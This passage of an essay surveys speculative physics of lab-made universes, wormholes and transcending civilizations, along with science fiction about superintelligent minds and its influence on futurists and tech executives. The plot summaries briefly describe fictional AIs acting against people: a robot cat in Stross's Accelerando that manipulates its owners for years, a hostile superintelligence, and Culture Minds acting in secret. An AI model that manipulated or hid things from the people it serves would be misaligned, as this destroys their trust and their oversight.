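A false vacuum this dense tends to collapse under its own gravity unless it starts out expanding extremely fast. In *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (1987), Edward Farhi and Guth proved that any spherical bubble of false vacuum that grows beyond a critical size must have begun in a singularity. They used Roger Penrose's theorem that matter collapsing fast enough must end in a singularity. The same theorem with time reversed implies that a region expanding fast enough must have started in one. The Big Bang may have been such a starting point,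 but nobody has seen another or knows how to make one.

The proof covers only spherical bubbles, though Guth doubts that a different shape would help. It also assumes that energy density plus pressure is never negative, which is true of almost all matter in classical physics. Quantum fields can violate this assumption, but it's unclear whether they can do so over a large enough region.

Another possible way around the obstacle is quantum tunneling, in which a particle gets through a barrier that it doesn't have the energy to climb over. In *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory* (1990), Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven applied this to a bubble that weighs less than the critical 10 kilograms. Such a bubble could start without a singularity, but by classical physics it would expand to a maximum size and then collapse. They considered whether it could instead tunnel into a larger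 bubble of the same mass, which would go on to inflate.

The chance of success depends on how fast the new universe expands. Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues, in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, give it as roughly e^(−C/H²), where H is the expansion rate in Planck units, the natural units of quantum gravity, and C is a constant close to 1. For inflation at the energies of grand unified theories, which combine the forces other than gravity, this is about e^(−10^14), a decimal with some 43 trillion zeros after the point. Guth says that if the energy scale of the false vacuum were a thousand times higher, success would be likely.

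The calculation is uncertain. Its solution isn't an ordinary space-time, so Farhi, Guth and Guven had to invent what they called a "pseudomanifold" and conjecture that it gives the right probability. Willy Fischler, Daniel Morgan and Joseph Polchinski got the same answer by a different method, which gives the result some support. But *Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007) points out that the small bubble would have to jump across a black hole's horizon, which no signal could do. In the limit where the bubble has no mass, the original space-time seems to play no part in creating the new one.

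It may also be impossible to prepare the small bubble. Linde notes in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation* that the only known way to make one is to heat a region until it changes into false vacuum. In realistic models, the heat would then contain far more energy than the false vacuum, and the calculation doesn't apply to a hot bubble. *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory* argues that even if someone made the bubble, it would collapse so quickly that it would have almost no chance to tunnel.

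If false vacuum exists, general relativity describes fairly clearly how a large enough bubble of it would behave. The idea that anyone could make such a bubble without a singularity is a conjecture.

### What could get through

Creating a universe wouldn't help its makers if they couldn't send anything into it, and Andrei Linde, another founder of inflation theory, is pessimistic about their prospects. Energy conservation prevents anyone from drawing power from the new universe. Nobody could enter it, because it begins microscopically small and extremely dense and later disconnects from ours. A message written on it would be unreadable, because inflation would stretch the writing until the inhabitants lived "in a corner of one letter" for billions of years.

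Linde found one exception. The underlying theory of physics might allow many kinds of vacuum, each with its own particle masses and forces. If the makers could choose the new universe's vacuum, they could encode a message in its laws of physics. He jokes that our universe, with its strange mixture of particle masses, might be the work of a "physicist hacker".

Such a message would be short. String theorists often estimate that there are roughly 10^500 possible vacuums, and choosing freely among them would convey about 1,660 bits, or a couple of sentences of text. Garriga and his colleagues also doubt the premise, because it's unclear whether a new region can have different constants from its parent or whether its makers could control them.

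They consider sending a physical container instead. If dark energy never changes, bubbles of inflation will occasionally appear spontaneously in the distant future, and a durable container drifting through space might end up inside one. But they estimate that black holes will appear the same way e^(10^122) times as often, so a black hole would almost certainly swallow the container first.

The makers could improve the odds by placing the container at the center of the implosion that starts a new universe. The container would have to be smaller than the new universe's horizon, or the expansion would tear it apart. This limits the information it can hold to a maximum that Garriga and colleagues calculate as 1/(12H²) in natural units.

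This creates a trade-off, because the odds of success also depend on 1/H². If C is exactly 1, each additional bit of capacity makes success about 4,000 times less likely. For a universe that could receive a book of ten million bits, the odds of success would be about e^(−10^8), so the number of attempts needed would far exceed the number of particles in the visible universe.

Negative energy could remove the need for tunneling. But the known limits on how much of it can exist and for how long would allow this only at the highest possible expansion rate, where the container could hold less than one bit. These limits apply to fields that don't interact, and nobody knows how far they extend to other fields. Garriga and colleagues see some hope in this and suggest it's a good reason to fund research on negative energy.

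Another proposal is that gravity can never curve space-time beyond some maximum. If so, every black hole might contain a new inflating universe instead of a singularity, and sending a message to that universe would only require dropping the message into the black hole. This would be the easiest method by far, but it depends on an untested idea about quantum gravity.

If messages got through, their recipients could send messages of their own, and knowledge might survive the death of each civilization. *Many worlds in one* nevertheless calls the effort rather useless, because inflation produces infinitely many regions, in which infinitely many copies of any message will arise by chance anyway. This is a good objection if the sender only wants the message to exist somewhere, but a weaker one if the sender wants to help the inhabitants of a particular universe.

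### Wormholes that stay open

A lasting wormhole would be more useful than a message in a container, since people could travel through it in both directions. In 1988, Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever argued that an advanced civilization could make one. Guth explains that without negative energy, the wormhole would collapse before anything could get through. Garriga and colleagues note that creating a new universe would require negative energy only briefly, whereas a wormhole would need it for as long as it stayed open.

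Physicists have recently found wormhole solutions that need only the small amounts of negative energy that quantum theory allows. A model that Juan Maldacena, Alexey Milekhin and Fedor Popov published in 2018 uses particles similar to known ones to hold a wormhole open. But the journey through this wormhole takes longer than the journey through ordinary space, so it offers no way to travel faster than light. Nobody has shown how to make a shortcut or proved that one is impossible.

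### Kurzweil's intelligent universe

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The last begins when intelligence spreads from the Earth and saturates the matter and energy around it. He had already set out the reasoning in a talk, *The Intelligent Universe* (Kurzweil, 2002), where he distinguishes between "growing in", or computing with ever finer structures of matter, and "growing out", or using more matter. He expects inward growth to meet a barrier eventually, after which intelligence will mostly expand outward. He estimates that it will saturate the solar system during the 22nd century.

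Kurzweil then extends the trend to the whole universe. He says computing capacity grows at least a thousandfold per decade and so will grow by a factor of 10^90 in 300 years. He compares this with Lloyd's estimate that the matter in the universe could store about 10^90 bits, and concludes that intelligence could fill the universe within 300 years if the speed of light is not a limit.

The trend can't continue that long if nothing can travel faster than light. Starting from one of today's AI chips, thousandfold growth per decade would reach Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter in a little over a century. After that, capacity could grow only by adding matter. A civilization that expands at the speed of light for 300 years occupies only 3.4 times the volume it did after 200 years, but Kurzweil's trend requires capacity to grow by a factor of 10^30 over the same century.

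Kurzweil says repeatedly that getting around the speed of light is a conjecture, and that without wormholes or something similar, intelligence will spread slowly through the universe. He argues that sufficiently intelligent beings will find a shortcut if one exists. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to think one exists, and without one, dark energy would keep most of the galaxies we can see out of reach.

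Support for Kurzweil's claims varies widely. Lloyd's estimate applies known physics, the growth of computing is a historical trend that Kurzweil extrapolates for three more centuries, and the idea that intelligence could spread faster than light is a guess. A civilization could still fill a galaxy without new physics, given enough time.

### Smart's transcension hypothesis

In *The Transcension Hypothesis*, the futurist John Smart (2011) proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilization moves into "inner space" instead of expanding outward, using ever smaller, denser and more efficient machinery until it reaches a state like a black hole. Outside observers could then no longer detect it. This would explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of other civilizations even though many could be much older than ours.

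Smart's main evidence is that, over cosmic history, the most complex things in the universe have occupied smaller and smaller regions, from galaxies to habitable zones around stars, then planetary surfaces, then cities and perhaps soon computers. He grants that complex systems also spread, as when life colonized the land, but he says they stop spreading when they reach their local limits or give rise to something more complex.

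Smart compares the universe to a growing organism to explain why every civilization would follow this pattern. Identical twins differ in many details but go through the same stages in the same order. Biologists call this predictable sequence development, and Smart suggests that withdrawal into inner space is a developmental stage for civilizations, although what each one invents would still vary.

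The historical pattern is weak evidence because it comes from a single planet, and whether complexity has become more concentrated depends on what one counts as its leading edge. Miniaturization also hasn't made computing as a whole smaller. Kurzweil points out that as chips have shrunk, the industry has built more of them every year. Vidal similarly observes that humanity has used energy more and more efficiently, but also in ever larger amounts.

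It's also unclear whether black holes would be an attractive destination. Smart describes them as apparently ideal for computing, learning, harvesting energy, traveling into the future and merging with other civilizations. But Lloyd's black-hole computer has very little memory, and anyone who crossed the horizon could never report back.

### One civilization that refuses to withdraw

Smart's hypothesis has to hold for almost every civilization, because a single expanding one could become visible everywhere. Smart says that intelligence could have arisen one to three billion years earlier nearer the center of the galaxy. Probes traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. Kurzweil can imagine one advanced civilization choosing to hide, but not every one of millions or billions.

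Smart replies that civilizations that stayed in ordinary space would be "developmental failures", which are very rare among organisms far enough along in their development. He also argues that a message from an advanced civilization would push its recipients to develop as the sender had, reducing the variety of what civilizations discover. If advanced civilizations all come to value that variety, they might adopt an ethical rule against sending messages or probes.

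But even rare failures would break the pattern if they can multiply. If a million civilizations have arisen in the galaxy and one in a thousand fails to withdraw, a thousand civilizations are expanding. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. Cancer is an awkward comparison for the proposal, since it begins when a few cells escape the controls on development and keep dividing. The ethical rule has the same weakness, because one civilization that rejects it could fill the galaxy with probes.

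If only a handful of civilizations have ever existed, Smart's failure rate doesn't have to be so low. But then the silence hardly needs a special explanation. Kurzweil thinks, more simply, that we see no other civilizations because we are probably the first.

### Universes that reproduce

Organisms develop reliably because natural selection has favored reliable development over many generations. Smart's comparison would be much stronger if universes had ancestors too, and he suggests that they might. The physicist Lee Smolin proposed in the 1990s that black holes produce new universes with slightly different physical constants. Universes that form many black holes would have more descendants, so most universes would end up with constants that favor black holes.

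In 1995, the astronomer Edward Harrison gave intelligent life a role in this process. He suggested that advanced beings create universes with physical constants like their own, so universes suitable for intelligence become more common. James Gardner wrote the first book devoted to the idea. Vidal, who calls it "cosmological artificial selection", sees survival as a motive. Stars burn out and the universe eventually runs out of usable energy, so if life can't survive here forever, it might continue in a new universe.

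Selection requires inheritance, so the constants of a new universe would have to resemble its parent's closely but not always exactly. This is the part of the proposals that depends most on unknown physics. Garriga and colleagues doubt that the constants can change at all, while other theories allow them to take almost any value. Intelligence would also have to make universes often enough to affect the totals, and it would face odds like e^(−10^14) if it had to rely on tunneling at ordinary grand unified energies. Selection also can't explain the first universe that produced intelligent life, because no one made it.

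General relativity supports only a small part of this, that an inflating region can separate from its parent universe. The creation of universes by intelligent beings is conjecture, and a long line of descent among universes is an extrapolation from biology. Even if all of it were true, the makers could not enter the universe they had made. *Child Universes in the Laboratory* (Ansoldi and Guendelman, 2006) lists whether anyone could detect such a universe among the open questions.

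### What observation could count against withdrawal

Smart's hypothesis makes some predictions about this universe. He expects the accidental radio signals from each young civilization to stop once it develops machine intelligence. He also expects astronomers to find that planets with signs of life are less common nearer the center of the galaxy, where the oldest civilizations would already have withdrawn.

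The clearest evidence against his proposal would be a civilization much older than ours that was still spreading or broadcasting. One example would be a galaxy where machines had turned most of the starlight into waste heat, though searches so far have found no confirmed case. He could call one such galaxy a developmental failure, but several would contradict his claim that failures are very rare. It would also count against his proposal if signs of life were as common on planets in his inner zone as elsewhere.

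Evidence in his favor would be much harder to interpret. We would also observe silence if nobody else existed, and exploding stars could make life rarer near the galactic center without any civilization withdrawing. Smart accepts that today's science may be unable to prove his hypothesis. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also explains the silence by supposing that advanced civilizations have withdrawn beyond detection, but we can't test that supposition from silence alone.

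Vidal suggests looking at X-ray binaries, pairs in which a neutron star or black hole draws gas from a companion star. He thinks some of them might be civilizations that feed on stars, which would make even a very dense civilization visible. But gas heats up and gives off X-rays as it falls toward any neutron star or black hole, so astronomers would need to find behavior that gravity and hot gas can't explain.

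## Science fiction about minds that outgrow space-time

Astronomers who search for advanced civilizations look for things that nature alone can't explain. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined civilizations so old that astronomers could never find them this way, because nature itself is their work. His story "The New Cosmogony" (1971) is one of a few works in which minds grow until they rewrite the laws of space-time, leave it, or reach whatever lies beneath it. A careful writer can make clear what such a mind would need and which physical law stands in its way, though a story can't show that any of this is possible.

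### Physical law as something made

Lem wrote "The New Cosmogony" as a Nobel Prize lecture by an invented physicist. In the lecture, the first civilizations arose billions of years ago, when the laws of physics still varied from region to region. Each changed the laws around it to suit itself. When the altered regions met, their laws clashed, and the civilizations gradually settled on a common physics, the one people study today. The Players, as Lem calls these civilizations, don't exchange messages, since each can work out what the others are doing by observing physics. They keep the speed of light finite and the universe expanding so that newcomers stay too far apart to form alliances.

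This would explain why we have found no sign of alien civilizations, as Smart's transcension hypothesis does, and it is just as hard to test. A universe arranged by the Players would look like one with fixed laws and no other civilizations. We could tell the two apart only if the laws varied from place to place or changed over time, and physicists have confirmed neither.

Lem's civilizations reach a truce, but those in Liu Cixin's novel *Death's End* (2010) use the laws of physics as weapons. An alien destroys the solar system by throwing a small sheet toward it, which makes three-dimensional space collapse into two dimensions. The planets flatten into enormous pictures, and everyone on them dies. Only a ship traveling at the speed of light could escape. The collapse never stops, so civilizations that use this weapon must eventually become two-dimensional to survive. The novel's universe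 began with ten dimensions and a much higher speed of light, but earlier wars greatly reduced both.

String theory has ten dimensions, and physicists usually suppose that six of them are curled up too small to notice. No known process could flatten one of the three large dimensions of space. Liu also doesn't explain how a flat mind would work, given that one nerve can't pass over another in two dimensions. Flat minds may still be possible, because mathematicians have proved that the Game of Life, a simple system of cells on a flat grid, can compute anything an ordinary computer can. In Liu's universe, greater intelligence brings more control over space-time, which leaves less and less room to live in.

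### Leaving space behind

In Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956), two tipsy technicians bet five dollars on whether anyone could reverse entropy, the gradual running down of the universe. They ask Multivac, a computer miles across, which prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER". Over the next ten trillion years, people ask Multivac's successors the same question and get nearly the same reply.

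Asimov's machines grow by recursive self-improvement, which he described nine years before Good's paper. By the middle of the story, humans have no part in building them. Each computer gathers data for a million years or more, then designs a better one that absorbs its memories. By Ord's analysis, growth cannot be singular if every round of improvement takes this long. The machines also gradually leave space. One is a thousand feet across, a later one is visible only as a two-foot globe, and no part of the Cosmic AC is in space. It exists in "hyperspace" and is made of neither matter nor energy.

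People in the story expand faster than their computers do. Their population doubles every ten years, and one character calculates that they will fill a million galaxies in a thousand years and the known universe in ten thousand. But at that rate, they would fill a million galaxies in only 200 years and all hundred billion in about 365. Asimov makes this expansion possible by letting ships jump through hyperspace instantly.

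Eventually the stars die, the last human minds merge with the computer, and matter, energy, space and time come to an end. The computer, now called AC, goes on thinking because one question is still unanswered. It compares all its data in every possible way, discovers how to reverse entropy, and begins a new universe with the words "LET THERE BE LIGHT!"

Asimov never explains how AC gets around the second law of thermodynamics. He assumes, as the Cosmic AC says outright, that no problem is insoluble in all conceivable circumstances. But more data and thought can't solve every problem. If the second law has no exceptions, a complete record of the universe would only confirm that it has none.

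Asimov also gives hyperspace whatever properties the plot needs. AC works there without energy and plans the new universe step by step, during what Asimov calls a "timeless interval". The steps have an order, so AC needs something that works like time to carry them out. AC therefore seems to move into a second space-time with more convenient laws rather than outgrow space-time altogether.

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ancient explorers who left a black monolith on the Moon had moved first their brains and then their thoughts alone into machines, and finally learned to store knowledge in the structure of space. The monolith's sides are in the proportions 1 to 4 to 9, the squares of the first three whole numbers, and Clarke hints that the series continues into further dimensions. Through another monolith, the astronaut David Bowman reaches a place where the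 explorers' powers turn him into a being like them.

Clarke doesn't say how empty space could hold a thought. In general relativity, empty space can carry gravitational waves, but they spread out at the speed of light. In the 1950s, the physicist John Wheeler studied clumps of these waves held together by their own gravity, but later work indicated that they would be unstable. A memory needs a pattern that stays in place, so Clarke's explorers would need a theory in which space has smaller parts that someone can arrange.

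### Egan's physicists

The Australian writer Greg Egan builds stories on theories of this kind. *The Planck Dive* (Egan, 1998) describes five people who live as software near a black hole of twelve solar masses. They send copies of themselves into it to find out what space-time is like at the smallest scale. The originals stay outside, and the copies know that they will almost certainly die.

Inside the hole, the copies run on two beams of light that circle in opposite directions. Pulses in the beams store the copies' memories and compute by interacting as they pass through one another. Tiny machines sent in ahead steer the collapse, repeatedly changing the direction in which space stretches so that the light can keep circling. Each circuit takes a hundredth as long as the one before, but the light's frequency rises to match, so the copies experience half an hour on every circuit.

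This is a small version of Tipler's plan for a collapsing universe, and one character mentions "Tiplerian theology." All the circuits together would last only about 1 percent longer than the first, so if time were continuous, infinitely many half-hours could fit into a few microseconds. In the story, however, time comes in steps of about 10^-43 seconds, which limits the frequency of light waves and therefore the number of circuits. A path that starts a kilometer long and shrinks a hundredfold on each circuit reaches the Planck length after 19 circuits, or less than ten hours of experience.

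In quantum mechanics, each way an event can happen has a phase, an angle that determines whether different ways reinforce or cancel each other. Just before the end, the travelers discover that phases come from links between the alternatives, all of which belong to one larger network. They check whether this knowledge could help them escape, and find that it can't. Like Etesi and Németi's traveler, they can never tell anyone outside what they learned.

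Egan invented this explanation of phase, but he extended a real line of research. His characters start from a theory that combines Sakharov's proposal about gravity with Penrose's idea of building directions in space from the spins of particles. Egan takes the largest liberty with the engineering, since the machines have a fraction of a millisecond to control a chaotic collapse.

In Egan's *Schild's Ladder* (2002), everything in physics is made of the smaller parts that Clarke would need. Space is a graph, a set of points whose only properties are their connections to one another. A region's volume is the number of points in it, and a surface's area is the number of connections that cross it. Time is a count of changes from one graph to the next. Particles are flaws in the pattern. A photon is a ring of six points that alternately have three and five connections instead of the usual four.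 Laws called the Sarumpaet rules give the quantum probabilities of each change, and twenty thousand years of experiments have never contradicted them.

A physicist named Cass designs a graph unlike that of any known space. Under the Sarumpaet rules, it should last six trillionths of a second before ordinary space takes over again. Her hosts ask what would happen if it lasted longer. Relativity and quantum theory had both given absurd results when physicists pushed them too far, which showed that they were approximations. The Sarumpaet rules never give such results, but a theory without contradictions can still be false where nobody has tested it. The group therefore plans fifteen preliminary experiments, each a little closer to the final one.

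According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Schild's Ladder*, the precautions fail and the new kind of space spreads outward at half the speed of light, swallowing whole planetary systems. Unlike Guth's laboratory universe, which would make its own space and pinch off from ours, Cass's replaces ours. Some of Egan's characters want to study and preserve the new region, while others want to destroy it. They eventually discover living things inside, made of patterns in a graph with different laws. Of all these stories, this one comes closest to a mind that runs directly on what space-time arises from, though every mind in it still obeys the laws of the graph it lives in. According to the Kirkus review of the novel, "only the speed of light remains inviolate" among people who can otherwise shape matter and space to order.

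### How to write a mind nobody can imagine

Egan's characters are brilliant but recognizably human, which avoids a difficulty Vinge described in his 1993 essay. Writers of technically careful science fiction had once set superhuman beings millions of years in the future, but when they extrapolated seriously, they now found "an opaque wall across the future" much closer than that. Even an empire among the planets seemed to belong to beings no writer could describe. A later version of the essay adds that space adventures of the early 21st century can be sorted by how their authors deal with superhuman machines. Vinge says he is one of the writers with a "bag of tricks" for denying that such machines are possible or keeping them out of the plot.

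Asimov's computers say little except one sentence, which they repeat for trillions of years, so readers never have to judge whether the computers sound like machines far beyond humanity. Clarke's explorers never speak, and readers know them only by what they left behind.

Lem made silence the subject of *Golem XIV* (1981). The American military builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its wars, but the best of them lose interest in strategy. One of these, Golem, agrees to lecture to scientists, while another, Honest Annie, won't talk to people at all. Golem claims that intelligence rises in separate levels, with "zones of silence" between them. A mind that enters such a zone loses contact with those below and may not survive to reach the next level. Finally Golem also stops speaking, and the people it leaves behind can't tell whether it rose to the next level or broke down.

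Lem's use of silence is better than simply refusing to describe the machine, because Golem first explains, in terms people can follow, why they will soon be unable to follow it. Lem also shows that Golem's silence proves little, and Etesi and Németi's traveler has the same problem. Golem's theory of levels contradicts the smooth scale that Chalmers's argument depends on. Under Golem's theory, a mind might improve for a long time and then reach a gap that no small step can cross.

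Vinge's own novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) divides the galaxy into zones whose physical laws limit how intelligent a mind can become. Near the center are the Unthinking Depths, where hardly any intelligence is possible. Around them is the Slow Zone, which includes the Earth. Nothing there travels faster than light, and machines never become more than tools. Further out is the Beyond, where ships can travel faster than light and more capable minds are possible. Outside that is the Transcend, home of the Powers, superintelligences that usually lose interest in lesser beings within a few years. People can have adventures in the Beyond because the laws of physics keep the Powers out of it.

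The plot begins when researchers at the edge of the Transcend open an ancient archive and release a hostile superintelligence, the Blight. One ship escapes to a medieval world at the bottom of the Beyond, carrying something that could stop the Blight. Vinge also uses a human go-between, Pham Nuwen, whom a friendly Power has assembled from old remains as its agent. When the Blight kills this Power, fragments of its plans survive in Pham's mind. He feels urges and sudden certainties that he can't explain, so readers see a superior mind only through its effects on a human one. He eventually traps the Blight by making the Slow Zone surge outward, which also strands many innocent civilizations.

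Astronomers have found no sign of such zones. Light from distant galaxies, from their centers to their edges, fits the same atomic physics as light in a laboratory. The zones reflect Vinge's assumption that a story about human beings after an intelligence explosion needs a limit on intelligence, and that setting one requires a change in physical law.

Iain M. Banks takes nearly the opposite approach in *Excession* (1996), one of his novels about the Culture, a rich and peaceful civilization run by artificial intelligences called Minds. The Minds live in spaceships and chat, joke and conspire in long exchanges of messages. They resemble very clever people, which makes them entertaining but less convincing as superior intelligences. Banks partly makes up for this with a black sphere that appears in deep space. It seems to be older than the universe and has links to energy in other dimensions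 that the Minds can't make. The Minds are as confused by it as humans would be, and Banks can describe their confusion much more easily than he could describe the sphere's thoughts.

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) uses satire. Three generations of one family live through an intelligence explosion that turns most of the solar system into computing hardware. The most advanced minds descend partly from automated companies and trade in an economy no human can understand. Kirkus Reviews describes swarms of microscopic intelligences that surround their star and convert all the spare mass they find into copies of themselves. The family's robot cat turns out to be an inhuman intelligence that has manipulated its owners for years. Stross shows people losing their jobs, their property and finally their planets to the new minds, without trying to show what those minds think about. Many readers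 will find this easier to believe than a machine that gives lectures.

All these devices keep readers outside the superior mind, and Vinge's essay suggests a reason besides the limits of a writer's intelligence. Stories depend on separate characters who stay more or less the same and can communicate only a little at a time. Vinge expected minds that copy and merge, which wouldn't be characters of this kind, and he thought that even the usual division into good and evil might not apply to them. In Asimov's story, trillions of people fuse into a single being called Man, but he still writes the scene as a conversation, in which Man at first talks to himself.

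Endless life causes a related difficulty, because a novelist can follow an immortal character only for a while. A mind that never grows will end up repeating itself, and one that grows forever may come to have no more sympathy with the person it once was than a person has with an embryo.

### What novelists and futurists took from each other

Ideas have moved in both directions between these stories and technical writing. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001*, and Clarke's novel credits Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the research that led to HAL, the spaceship's computer. *The Planck Dive* names Tipler, Penrose and Sakharov. In turn, ten of the eighteen further sources that Vinge lists at the end of his 1993 essay are fiction, including an Asimov robot story, Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* and two of Vinge's own stories. The list also includes Dyson's paper on endless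 life and a book that Tipler co-wrote.

Stross told AFP that one inspiration for *Accelerando* was Extropians, a mailing list whose members discussed self-improving AI, frozen bodies and space colonies. He also believes that Kurzweil "strip-mined" the list for his books, though Stross offers no evidence in the interview. The novel in turn influenced futurists. Danaylov (2011) says in *Charlie Stross* that *Accelerando* was part of the reason he started a blog and podcast about the singularity.

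Banks was a socialist who disliked the very rich, but his readers include heads of technology companies. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk recommended *Excession* and named the company that manages his private fortune after it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the Culture the best picture of a future after human-level AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited *The Player of Games*, another Culture novel, in an essay on what AI might achieve.

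These statements show what the executives read and admired, but not that a novel caused any decision. Boucher and McAvan argue more narrowly that the books supply a ready-made story for justifying plans and describing hopes. They also see a political problem in that story, because benevolent machines run the Culture and its citizens have little say in what those machines do in secret. This objection applies to any future in which people trust a mind whose reasoning they can't follow.

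Stross goes further in *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), a blog post about a talk he gave in Stuttgart that November, in which he warned against relying on the ideas of 20th-century science fiction. The title refers to a joke about a company that proudly builds the "Torment Nexus" from a novel that warned people not to build it. The joke fits his own *Accelerando* quite well, since the intelligence explosion in the novel drives the human characters out of the solar system.

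Because novelists and forecasters exchange ideas, a forecast's resemblance to a well-known novel does little to support it. If the forecaster and the novelist read the same mailing list, their agreement counts as one opinion. They have also exchanged ambitions and vocabulary more often than calculations, and nobody has derived a physical result from Asimov's hyperspace or Vinge's zones.

### Religious stories in technical dress

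Many readers have noticed that these stories resemble older religious stories. AC's final words are the ones God uses to create light in the Book of Genesis. Clarke's astronaut is reborn as a child with enormous powers. Vinge imagines the best outcome of the singularity as "a time unending, where we can truly know one another", and ends his essay with Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it grows beyond our understanding. By that definition, a mind could be God without leaving space-time, because it would only have to exceed our understanding.

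Some critics think the resemblance explains why people believe in the singularity. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn lost her faith after studying at a Bible college. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she describes how Kurzweil's books then attracted her with promises close to the ones she had given up, such as resurrection and eternal life. Stross told AFP that a group of movements including transhumanism and longtermism results when technically minded former Christians "reinvent religion". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the historian Émile Torres had already named these seven movements TESCREAL, after their initials.

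Stross also points to Cosmism, a movement that began in 19th-century Russia. In an interview reported by The Space Review, he describes it as a religious belief that humanity's future lies among the stars, and as a foundation of the Soviet space program. Its founder, Nikolai Fyodorov, wanted science to raise everyone who had ever died. His goal closely resembles Tipler's hope that minds near the end of time will recreate the dead as simulations. But it's much harder to show that Fyodorov influenced American futurists, since people who fear death and admire science could arrive at the same idea separately.

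Broderick (2012), a science fiction writer and critic, leaves more room for an unprecedented change, even if people have only old words to describe it. He asks whether the coming change might be "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia but some secular mix of both", where the Parousia is the second coming of Christ.

The usual reply to the religious reading is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The Catholic priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe began in a single hot, dense "primeval atom", and opponents of the Big Bang complained that it sounded like the biblical creation. Observations later confirmed that the early universe was hot and dense. Likewise, observations contradicted Tipler's predictions, and would have done so even if he had never mentioned God.

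Egan makes a similar reply in *The Planck Dive*. A visitor named Prospero, who wants to turn the expedition into a legend, ignores the physics and invents motives for the travelers, such as a failed romance, an unspeakable crime and a wish to meet the gods. One of the team answers that ancient myths have similar shapes because retelling wore away their complications, much as a glacier would grind statues into round pebbles. On this view, critics who find a myth in every story about black holes may be reading it into the stories.

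In the same story, a character raises two objections to the promise of resurrection. She says that even infinite computing power couldn't bring back particular people, because too little information about them survives. A computer could instead simulate every possible conscious being, which would include all the dead. But she expects the simulations that suffer extremely to outnumber the rest by about ten thousand to one, so she thinks it would be wrong to try. Egan gives no source for this ratio, but both objections would apply no matter who had made the proposal.

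Where a belief comes from matters when the belief is offered as evidence. If thousands of people expect a superintelligence to defeat death, and most of them want this to be true, their number adds little to the case. People can also keep hoping after every plan for fulfilling the hope has failed. Stross has been working on fiction about this possibility. Two decades after *Accelerando*, he told AFP that he wonders what would happen if there were no singularity "but everybody believes in it". In one story in progress, humanity's distant descendants fight holy wars over who will set the rules in a heaven for uploaded minds, though nobody has built it yet.
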